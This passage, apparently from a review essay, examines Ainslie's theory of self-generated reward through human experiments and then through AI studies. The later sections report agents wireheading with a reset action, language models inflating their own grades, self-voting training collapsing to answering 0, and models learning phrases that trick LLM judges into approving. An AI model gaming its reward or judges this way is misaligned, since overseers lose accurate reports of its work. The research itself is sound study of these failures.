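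In a related experiment, *Introducing a Method for Calculating the Allocation of Attention*, the images were rows of digits, and a person who had attended to the wrong row had about a one-in-seven chance of guessing the answer. Suppose the top row is the target on 70% of trials. Someone who attends to it on a random 70% of trials picks the right row 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while someone who always attends to it is right 70% of the time. The 58% strategy is called *probability matching*, which is different from the matching law. In *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation*, people received no feedback and stayed closer to probability matching than to the better strategy of always attending to the likelier row. Feedback, practice and incentives move people towards the better strategy in similar tasks where their choices are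 visible.

These results suggest that something rewards attention even when nobody confirms the answers, but they don't show what it is. Participants may have learned in primary school that correct sums bring praise, and the value those sums gained would take time to fade. Participants had also accepted the goal of answering correctly, so each answer could be rewarding as progress toward it. Ainslie would say that each answer was an occasion for reward. Longer experiments could test the praise explanation, because a value that depended on old praise should fade over thousands of unconfirmed answers.

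### Hurrying for money that comes later anyway

Experiments with money come closer to separating a milestone from its outcome. Wittmann and colleagues (2010) had people choose between small amounts of money at delays of only seconds. Ainslie reports that people discounted the later amounts very steeply, along a hyperbolic curve, even though the experimenters paid out all the money at the end. A similar experiment the year before also found steep discounting, but the shape of its curve was unclear.

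Suppose a person can have 10 cents credited after five seconds or 20 cents after thirty, and will receive the money an hour later in either case. Waiting for the larger credit doesn't delay her spending, so if she cares only about what the money will buy, she should take the 20 cents every time. If she often takes the 10, the credit itself must have some immediate value for her. Activity in the striatum, part of the brain's reward system, was consistent with people's choices. Wittmann compared the amounts to points in a video game.

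Other findings on impatience are easier to explain. Ainslie cites experiments in which undergraduates chose a short, immediate break from unpleasant noise over a much longer break tens of seconds later. People feel relief from noise when they get it, so impatience for it needs no special theory. He also mentions an English lender that advertised an annual interest rate of 1,734%, but its customers may have wanted to spend the money at once, which Wittmann's participants could not do.

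The psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley describe money as both a "tool", which people value for what it buys, and a "drug", which affects them directly. Steep discounting of credits fits the drug description better, but ordinary reward learning could also explain it. Being paid earlier has usually let people spend earlier, so quick credits may have acquired a value that persists for a while in an unusual experiment. On this explanation, the value should disappear once participants have played for long enough. People may also have chosen quick credits to avoid the boredom of waiting. The result is good evidence that reward can attach to a credit before the money arrives, but it doesn't show that people assigned the reward themselves.

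### Dread and unexplained gifts

Pain provides a clearer test of whether waiting itself affects people. A simple value learner with a discount factor of 0.9 would treat a shock of 10 as 9 if it came one step later, so it would always put the shock off. Many people choose to get the shock sooner instead. Berns and colleagues (2006) studied this *dread*. *Social discounting of pain* notes that they used the word for both the state of waiting for pain and its effect on choices.

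*Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* reports an experiment with real, moderately painful electric shocks. Of 33 participants, 26 preferred to have the same pain sooner, and they would accept more pain to avoid the wait. The preference grew with the delay and then levelled off. Choices about imaginary dental appointments showed the same pattern. The best-fitting model adds up all the dread a person expects to feel, with dread growing exponentially as the pain approaches.

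Suppose a shock causes a person 10 units of discomfort, and dread adds 2 units in the last minute of waiting, 1 in the minute before that, and so on, halving with each minute further back. A shock in one minute then causes 12 units in total, a shock in two minutes 13, and a shock in an hour almost 14. She would rather have a shock of 11 units now than one of 10 in a minute. The total levels off because the early minutes of a long wait add hardly any dread. The full model also discounts future pain, but this example doesn't.

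The simplest model of reward learning, which counts only the shock itself, can't explain these choices. An expected event evidently has downsides before it arrives, and by analogy the botanist could get reward from a finished book before it appears. But people don't seem to choose to dread a shock, and an inborn response to threat would produce the same result. The choices also don't prove that waiting feels bad. *Social discounting of pain* uses "dread" only as a label for choosing the earlier pain, since people may want it "out of the way" for other reasons.

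People may use up the reward of a pleasant event by understanding it too quickly. In *The pleasures of uncertainty*, Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2005) created small pleasant events in three settings. In one, people received an unexpected dollar coin attached to a card. Some got a card with text that was easy to understand, and others got one with text that was hard to understand. People's good moods lasted longer when they couldn't make sense of the event.

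Wilson's explanation is that making sense of a pleasant event reduces the pleasure it brings. *How to Feel More Pleasure* (Dean, 2008) adds that the same tendency normally helps people recover from upsetting events. Wilson's explanation fits Ainslie's claim that anticipation and explanation use up an appetite. It also fits a learner who is rewarded by surprise, because an event stops surprising her once she understands it.

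One of Wilson's findings doesn't fit Ainslie's theory well. When the researchers asked other people which condition they would prefer, those people overwhelmingly chose the one with the explanation and tended to predict it would put them in a better mood. Ainslie thinks people learn from childhood to protect their appetites from impatience. Impatience could explain why someone holding the card wants to understand it at once, but not why people who are only imagining the gift also prefer the explanation. A hyperbolic discounter should choose the longer pleasure when neither option is immediate. Perhaps people learn to protect their appetites only in activities they know well, such as reading detective novels, and getting a coin from a stranger is too unfamiliar.

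### Why people stick with what they have chosen

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, review experiments in which people stay with a chosen goal even when switching would earn them more. They propose that this stubbornness is often useful because it saves thought, protects people from distraction, and motivates them when external reward is missing.

A botanist who has settled on mosses doesn't have to consider ferns every morning. She can plan her fieldwork instead, and she avoids the mental effort of switching subjects. But avoiding this effort can't fully explain why people stick to their goals, since they readily change how they pursue a goal while refusing to reconsider the goal itself. If a landslide blocks the road to her usual bog, she will probably make a long detour to another bog rather than study the ferns beside the road.

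A settled goal can also protect people from temptation. In one experiment, reminding participants of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognize a word for a related temptation, such as "basketball". Holton and colleagues suggest that goals may guard against the preference reversals that hyperbolic discounting produces, because people who don't notice a temptation don't have to resist it.

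A goal can save thought and prevent distraction by keeping people from considering alternatives, even if progress isn't rewarding. Holton and colleagues think that in other cases, a goal generates its own reward signals, which give actions a bonus. A child may work on a tower of blocks for half an hour and knock it down as soon as it is finished. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may play a sport for company or exercise, but once the game starts, they want to win. A concrete target, such as winning, guides the next move better than a wish for good health.

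The tower is a good example of reward that doesn't depend on keeping the result, though the child may also enjoy knocking it down. Football shows that a person's reasons for starting an activity can differ from what drives her during it. Neither example shows where the reward comes from. Holton and colleagues say it is an open question when and how goals become intrinsically rewarding.

Chu and Schulz (2022) tested whether people commit to a goal before they have put anything into it. Adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require before choosing, and others learned it afterwards. Those who chose first tended to stick with their choice once they knew what it required, although they had not yet put any time or effort into it. This rules out *sunk costs*, the reluctance to waste what one has already put in, as the only cause of persistence.

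The result is also a problem for a theory in which people compare only predicted outcomes. Choosing a goal doesn't change what it will require or bring, and comparing the two orders controls for how much people liked each goal beforehand. But the experiment doesn't separate several possible explanations. The choice could have made progress more rewarding, made people stop thinking about the alternative, or made them want to seem consistent to the experimenter. Ainslie would add that they had staked a little interest on the goal.

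A 2024 experiment by Holton and colleagues comes closest to a devaluation test. Participants worked step by step towards a chosen goal while learning the current values of that goal and its alternatives. These values changed independently, so participants should sometimes have switched goals. As they made progress, they increasingly ignored good news about the alternatives but still reacted to bad news about their own goal.

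Suppose a participant's goal is worth 20 and the alternative is worth 15. The alternative moves ahead by 3 if her goal falls to 12 or if the alternative rises to 23. A learner that compared the two values would be equally likely to switch in both cases, but people switched more readily when their own goal lost value. The more committed participants were also worse at reporting what the alternatives looked like, which suggests that commitment works at least partly by filtering out the alternatives.

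The reaction to bad news counts against the idea that progress is just as rewarding whatever the outcome is worth. Participants cared about the value of what they were working towards. However, they were playing a laboratory game, not pursuing a goal that had interested them for years. Their choices to stay or leave also don't show whether each step was rewarding in itself.

### Progress, speed and giving up

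Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) modelled persistence by analogy with momentum in physics, which is mass times velocity. According to Holton and colleagues, the model defines a goal's momentum as progress times the rate of progress, and this momentum influences how much a person values the goal. Holton and colleagues list this work among the studies in which people persisted more than reward alone would justify.

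Here is how momentum and sunk costs differ for the guide, which needs 800 entries:

| Entries finished | Entries per month | Momentum | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 30 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 20 |
| 700 | 0 | 0 | No end in sight |

A botanist who has finished 700 entries but is now stuck has the most to lose by giving up, so sunk costs should keep her going. Because her momentum is zero, the model can explain why someone like her might abandon a nearly finished project after progress stops, which a theory based only on past effort cannot.

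Ordinary discounting makes many of the same predictions, because the time left to finish (last column) also affects how much the finished book is worth today. More progress and a faster pace both shorten that time. The predictions differ for the top two rows, because the botanist with 200 entries will finish ten months sooner than the one with 400 but has the same momentum. If both expect the same benefit from the book and discount at the same rate, discounting predicts that the one with 200 will persist more.

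Devaluation would also show how momentum affects value. If momentum multiplies the value of the outcome, cancelling the book should leave no motivation. If momentum adds a separate reward for making progress, some motivation should remain. In that case, momentum would describe when progress is rewarding but not why, so Ainslie and goal theorists could both accept that description.

Research on giving up goals provides some indirect evidence. If failing to make progress is unpleasant in itself, people who can let go of unreachable goals should feel better. A meta-analysis that Holton and colleagues cite found that this ability was associated with lower stress and fewer negative feelings in the general population, but with more depressive symptoms among people at risk of depression. These correlations don't establish causation, since depression may make people give up goals.

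### Do people pay too much for milestones?

A more direct test would measure how much people would pay to reach a milestone. If a milestone is valuable only because it predicts a prize, it can't be worth more than the prize. If people would pay more than that, they must also value the milestone for some other reason. Ainslie wrote in 2013 that he knew of no controlled research on people paying more for an outcome than it is objectively worth. He had in mind cases like hunting for petrol that is a few pence cheaper.

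Some of the evidence comes close to showing that distant goals run on reward felt now. In the shock experiment, participants accepted extra pain to shorten the wait, and in studies of persistence, people gave up earnings to stay with their goals. Gershman supports his theory that people seek pleasant surprises with findings that they prefer payments that rise over time, even when they receive less in total. But a person may also choose rising pay because she doesn't trust herself to save, or because she expects to need more money later.

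Ainslie also mentions "counting coup" among the Plains Indians, who valued striking the first blow against an enemy more than defeating him. A warrior who struck first could gain his group's admiration, so the blow may have predicted a social reward that the victory didn't. The custom therefore may not be a case of a milestone becoming worth more than the goal, though it looks like one.

In all of these cases, people give up part of an outcome for something about the way they reach it. None of the cases separates how much they give up for a milestone from how much they give up for comfort, saved effort or social approval.

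### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could recruit adults to identify mosses from photographs at home for eight weeks. Each would choose a region and fill in a private chart, with one square for every ten correct identifications. Completing the chart would earn them £100. Occasionally, participants would state how much they would pay to work on a set of photographs that fills a square, and how much for an equally interesting set that doesn't. The difference would measure how much they value filling the square. A randomly drawn price would then determine whether they bought the set, so they would have no reason to misstate its value to them.

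Halfway through, the researchers would pay some participants the full £100 and explain that completing the chart would earn nothing more. This removes the future outcome without making anyone poorer or leaving any doubt about whether the prize might still come. It also resembles a scholar's retirement on a secure pension. Other groups would keep the prize but fill their squares in different ways. The theories predict different changes in price:

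| Change | Squares only predict the prize | A chosen goal makes squares rewarding | Squares are occasions for self-generated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers pay the prize early | Falls to zero | Stays the same while the person keeps the goal | Falls partly, but less if a museum will still use the identifications |
| They pay it early for a chart they assigned | Falls to zero | Falls close to zero unless the person has adopted the goal | Depends on how much interest has grown |
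| The prize stays, but each square becomes ten small ones | Same total for the same work | Same total for the same work | Lower total, because small squares are less singular |
| The prize stays, and the person fills many squares in one evening, then rests | No fall during the evening | No fall during the evening | Falls during the evening and recovers after the rest |

The early payment distinguishes prediction from the other explanations. The last two rows are needed to distinguish goals from occasions, because either could explain why a person still wants squares without a prize. Asking for two prices matters most in the last row, where someone may be tired of all photographs and not just of squares.

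If 60% of people in one group still pay for squares, compared with 40% in another, researchers would need about 95 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would require about 475 people, far more than the 33, 64 and 98 in the experiments on shocks, attention and walking.

Eight weeks is too short to create a devotion like the botanist's, so researchers could also study people who already have a long-standing interest, such as players of an online game whose owner has announced that it will close. On the last evening, reaching a new level can't bring a player any future advantage in the game. If she still gives up money or sleep to reach it while playing alone, she isn't doing so because she predicts later success in the game. She might still be acting out of habit, so the researchers should also offer her an easy way to skip straight to the level. She should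 accept if she only wants to have the level, but refuse if she wants to earn the moment of reaching it.

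## Does a limited appetite stop self-reward from taking over? Evidence from artificial learners

Researchers can give a learning program a way to satisfy its appetite for achievement at will, which they cannot do for a person. They can therefore use such programs to test Ainslie's reply to the inflation objection.

In Ainslie's theory, appetite and events outside a person's control both limit self-reward. If a limited appetite is enough on its own, an agent that can reward itself at any moment should do so until there is little more to gain, then turn to its other goals. If it isn't enough, the agent will neglect those goals unless the timing of its rewards depends on something it can't control.

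### A free way to satisfy every need

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on two puzzles set in small grids of rooms. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent earns a reward of up to 1 for finishing, less if it takes longer, and nothing if it runs out of steps.

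Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Every need started at 0.5 and grew a little at each step, up to a maximum of 1. Metoyer used a version of Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction rule, which rewarded an agent when a need fell and penalized it when a need grew. Picking up the key or opening the door reduced the matching need to 0, while each new view reduced the need to see new views by 0.1.

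In some runs, the agent also had an action that reset all three needs to 0. In the matching runs, the same action did nothing. Using the reset is a simple form of wireheading, because the agent changes the quantity its reward depends on without doing anything to the key or the door.

Training lasted two million steps, and Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent was finishing the puzzle at least 90% of the time by the end. Agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. They solved KeyCorridor in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

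### Why solving the puzzle still paid more

A higher reward for resetting does not explain why these agents neglected the puzzle. An agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and an immediate reset gives a reward of 0.75. Under drive reduction, any later growth in the needs subtracts as much reward as the next reset adds, so the agent can never gain more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt at the puzzle, however often it resets them.

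The agent can collect this 0.75 and also solve the puzzle. A typical DoorKey layout has a 17-step solution, which earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640 = 0.98, or about 0.83 after discounting at 0.99 per step. An agent that resets its needs and walks straight to the goal therefore gets nearly 1.6. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found a solution worth more than 0.75 in every one. At the growth rates that Metoyer combined with the reset, the best solution always earned at least 1.46. The best policy used the reset once or twice, but this added very little. In a simplified version of DoorKey with slowly growing needs, the best policy earned only 0.012 more than solving the puzzle without the reset.

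The agents that failed behaved close to randomly overall, unlike rats that work without pause to stimulate their own brains. Metoyer tried four combinations of settings in DoorKey, and the agents used the reset on about 6%, 10%, 19% and 27% of steps. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use it on 14%. The agents usually picked up the key, but they opened the door in only about one attempt in six and wandered around until time ran out. Even so, they collected 93–96% of the reward that their needs could provide.

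Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. A random agent would use the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which should keep its needs low without any skill. It would seldom reach the goal, so that reward would be hard to pick out among the small gains from resetting. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, half of them within about the first 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 had begun to learn the puzzle before their success declined. The reset mostly kept agents from learning the goal, and seldom displaced a goal they had already learned.

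### Putting a price on the reset

Metoyer then charged agents for each use of the reset. The table gives results for DoorKey, with needs growing by 1/160 per step:

| Reward the agent could get besides the reward for solving | Runs solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Relief of needs, with no reset | 20 |
| Relief of needs, with a free reset | 1 |
| Relief of needs, with a reset costing 0.01 | 3 |
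| Relief of needs, with a reset costing 0.1 | 20 |
| Relief of needs, with a reset costing 1 | 20 |

With a reset penalty of 0.1, agents learned to solve the puzzle in all 20 runs, though more slowly than agents without a reset. In 7 of those runs, they still used the reset at least once per attempt on average. In the simplified puzzle, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. The penalty of 0.01 was just below that threshold, and the penalty of 0.1 was well above it. Metoyer had expected agents to keep resetting at 0.1 and to solve the puzzle in only 3 of 20 runs.

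In the first three rows, the same needs helped when the agent had to satisfy them by handling keys and doors, and did harm when it could satisfy them directly. Agents whose needs never grew back learned DoorKey about as fast as agents whose needs did, so the help came from being rewarded once for the key and once for the door, not from the needs growing back.

A limited appetite prevented one kind of abuse, but only under some training settings. For comparison, Metoyer gave some agents a fixed reward, with no limit, every time they picked something up or opened or closed a door. In all 20 runs, these agents kept dropping and picking up the key, about 297 times per attempt. Agents with needs that filled up and emptied never did this under the same training settings. With a different setting, which rescaled the feedback within each batch of experience, agents whose needs grew quickly did it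 in DoorKey in as many as 18 of 20 runs. The agents Metoyer examined lost reward by doing this because their other two needs went unmet.

This is a preprint by a single author, covering two small puzzles and one learning method. The method includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which Metoyer did not vary. A different bonus might change the result, since the failed agents behaved almost randomly. Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses were not supported, including the expectation that the pick-up-and-drop habit would also appear in KeyCorridor. The comparison between solving and resetting came after the experiments. That timing does not affect the cap of 0.75, which follows from the mathematics, but the value of solving comes from sampled layouts and assumes an agent that can see the whole grid. The agents in the experiments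 saw only a patch of 7 by 7 squares, but they could still learn the puzzle without the reset, so the narrow view does not explain the failures.

### When full marks never run out

Metoyer's cap depends on an appetite, since taking the reward leaves less to take until the needs have grown. An upper limit on each reward gives no such protection. Africa and Ting (2026) prove this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* for an agent whose reward always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose honest work earns at most 0.2 per round and the agent can award itself 1. The agent then gives up at least 0.8 in every round it works honestly. No discount factor changes this, because the agent can award itself 1 again in the next round whatever it does now.

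Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer, and the grade became its reward. In a second, it also graded itself, but an outside measure of accuracy set its reward. In a third, it gave no grade, and the outside measure again set the reward. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

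When Llama's own grades of its summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside rewards and no self-grading, both figures were about 0.20. The average gap between grades and accuracy was largest for summaries, at about 0.92, and only about 0.20 for film reviews. Inflated grades did not always come with low accuracy, since Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right.

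In the second condition, where grades had no effect on reward, models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so the link with reward accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. Part of the remainder may come from the scoring method, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text and can give a good summary a low score if it uses different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, models did not overrate themselves when grades had no effect on reward, which is stronger evidence that reward caused the inflation on those tasks. Africa and Ting tested only two fairly small models and warn that a more capable one might inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people decide to use it.

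Inflation here means that grades rise without the work improving. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, use the term for an unrelated training method that gradually scales up rewards.

### Rewarding agreement with oneself

Some developers deliberately let language models reward themselves, because checking millions of answers by hand is expensive. A common method is majority voting, in which the model answers the same problem many times and each answer that matches the most frequent one gets a reward of 1.

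*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with 32 answers per problem. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, this was as good as training with the correct answers. On the third, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward the model gave itself rose sharply. The model had begun to produce almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

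*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes another model that reached this point and gives two of its answers, one to a question about dissolving sugar and one to a question about the top speed of a wheel. In both cases, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It earned full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

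The early success and the later collapse have the same cause. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that voting makes a model more certain of whatever it already tends to answer. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best response to one round of voting raises it to

p′ = pw/(pw + 1 − p)

where w is greater than 1 and depends on how far training lets the model move from its previous behaviour. With w = 2, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time rises to 57%, then to 73%, 84% and 91%. If the answer is right, the model becomes reliably right, and if it is wrong, the model becomes reliably wrong. Actual training moves more slowly than this formula, but in the same direction.

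He and colleagues also trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it initially preferred. Across a set of problems, accuracy can still rise as long as the model's most common answers are usually right.

He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards based on votes or confidence, and all of them eventually failed, though not all in the same way. Rewarding the product of the probabilities of the words in an answer led to very short answers, since each extra word lowers the product. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, which is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

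Models trained on only 32 or 128 problems were an exception and remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more started to collapse. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model with few problems soon settles on one answer to each. All its attempts at a problem then earn the same reward, so no attempt does better than expected and learning stops. With thousands of fresh problems, giving the same answer to every problem is an easier way to reach agreement.

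*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that with N problems, certainty about each one grows at a rate proportional to 1/N, while a shared preference for one answer grows at a rate that does not depend on N. Adding problems therefore makes the shared preference more likely to dominate. However, what a model learns on one problem can carry over to others, and the paper finds that this opposing effect can keep additional problems from causing collapse.

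Wrong votes are not always harmful either. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all its majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on other tests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) suggests this may happen because each update averages over many different problems, so some of the errors from wrong votes cancel out. These findings show that self-generated reward can be useful for a while, even when it is inaccurate.

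### What keeps a self-made reward honest

One remedy for the collapse resembles Ainslie's idea of an occasion. Shafayat and colleagues had the model vote on the answer to every problem before training, then kept those answers fixed. Training remained stable and worked about as well as training with new votes at every step did at its peak. The fixed answers still came from the model, and some were wrong, but training was more stable because the model could no longer change them. Similarly, a hockey fan chooses her team freely but cannot decide during the match who has scored.

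*Co-rewarding* (2025) makes the votes harder to influence in another way, by checking them against votes on a rephrased version of the question. In its tests, these votes remained accurate, while the accuracy of ordinary majority votes dropped sharply.

An outside judge does not always stop self-reward from taking over. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model solve school mathematics problems and then answer the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward increased with the probability of a "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or to repeat its answer many times, and the judge tended to answer "Yes".

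Rentschler and Roberts then added three other models as judges and averaged their verdicts. Training did not change these judges, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that drew favorable verdicts from most of them. A judge protects a goal only if the agent cannot manipulate its verdicts, and showing the judge some true answers did more to prevent this than adding judges. Accuracy declined only slightly when the judge saw the true answer on 1% of the problems, and it stayed stable at 10%.

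In one experiment by He and colleagues, a model judged its own work without collapsing. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. About 200 steps into training, the model's verdicts became less accurate as it began exploiting its own leniency, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. He and colleagues count this as an external reward because arithmetic determines whether a solution is correct. But the model's verdict could still be wrong. The result suggests that an agent may not need an outside judge when its successes are easy to recognise, though a longer run would be more convincing, since the school mathematics model also did well until its training went on much longer.

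### How far these agents resemble Ainslie's card player

Ainslie's solitaire player learns that cheating makes the game boring. The artificial agents share only a few of her features, so they test the general claim that a limit on self-reward protects other goals, not his whole theory. Metoyer's result is clear evidence against the general claim for one kind of learner. The limit removed the incentive to neglect the puzzle, but most of the agents neglected it anyway.

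Of these agents, only Metoyer's have an appetite that self-reward uses up, and it differs from the one Ainslie describes. In Metoyer's agents, growing needs count as a loss, whereas Ainslie's account requires waiting to increase what a person can gain. If growing needs carried no penalty, an agent could wait until all three reached 1, reset them for a reward of 3, and do this four times in 640 steps, for a total of 12. Reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the attempt, so without discounting, the agent would do best to delay reaching it until the last moment. An appetite of Ainslie's kind limits how fast self-reward can accumulate, but not its lifetime total. His theory therefore depends even more on events that ration the reward.

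The penalty for using the reset is similar to the card player's disappointment at winning by cheating, because both are immediate. But Metoyer set the penalty and the agent could not lower it, whereas the card player's disappointment has to come from her own interest in the game.

Honest play builds up that interest, which gives the player something to lose. None of the artificial agents has anything like it. A reward of 1 counts the same in a language model's training whether it follows a hundred lazy answers or a hundred careful ones. Having something to lose might not have saved Metoyer's agents anyway. If every reset had reduced the value of reaching the goal, an agent that almost never reached it would have lost very little. The threat of spoiling a game works only on someone who already enjoys playing it honestly. This fits Ainslie's view that an interest has to grow gradually, but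 it also means his account needs something else to protect a new interest before there is much to lose.

The agents also lack habituation, the permanent loss of reward through familiarity. The need to explore in Metoyer's work comes closest, since a view counts only the first time in each attempt, but the reset satisfies that need without any new view. A model that answers 0 to every problem gets as much reward from the answer each time. If the reward shrank with each repetition, this trick would soon stop working, although the model might then settle on a different arbitrary answer for each problem. Rewarding surprise has its own weakness, because meaningless surprises, such as the outcomes of a slot machine, never become familiar. Metoyer mentions an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a television and an action that changed its channel. The television slowed their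 learning drastically, although some still found the goal.

Metoyer's agents also lacked hyperbolic discounting. They discounted by the same 1% at every step, so a goal 17 steps away kept about 85% of its value. Most of them never learned to solve the puzzle, so they were not planning to solve it and then giving in to temptation. Self-reward can evidently displace a goal without the kind of impatience that Ainslie considers central to human self-control. Steeper discounting would probably have made the reset even more attractive.

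But in Ainslie's account, impatience also gives people a reason to tie their reward to events they cannot control. The artificial agents could not do this. Shafayat and colleagues fixed the votes and Metoyer set the price, while Ainslie's card player is supposed to find such limits herself.

A further experiment could give Metoyer's agents that opportunity by adding a second action that disables the reset for the rest of the attempt. An agent would lose almost nothing by giving up the reset, since it adds so little to the best policy, and would be protected from its own aimless resetting. But an agent that has never learned the puzzle cannot discover this benefit, so researchers should also introduce the reset late, to agents that already solve DoorKey. Under some training settings, such agents almost never tried the spare action while it did nothing, so they might never discover that it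 had become a reset. Under another, they still chose it on about 8% of steps. If those agents found the reset and kept solving the puzzle, an established goal would have survived freely available self-reward. If they also learned to disable the reset, their behavior would be much closer to what Ainslie thinks people do.
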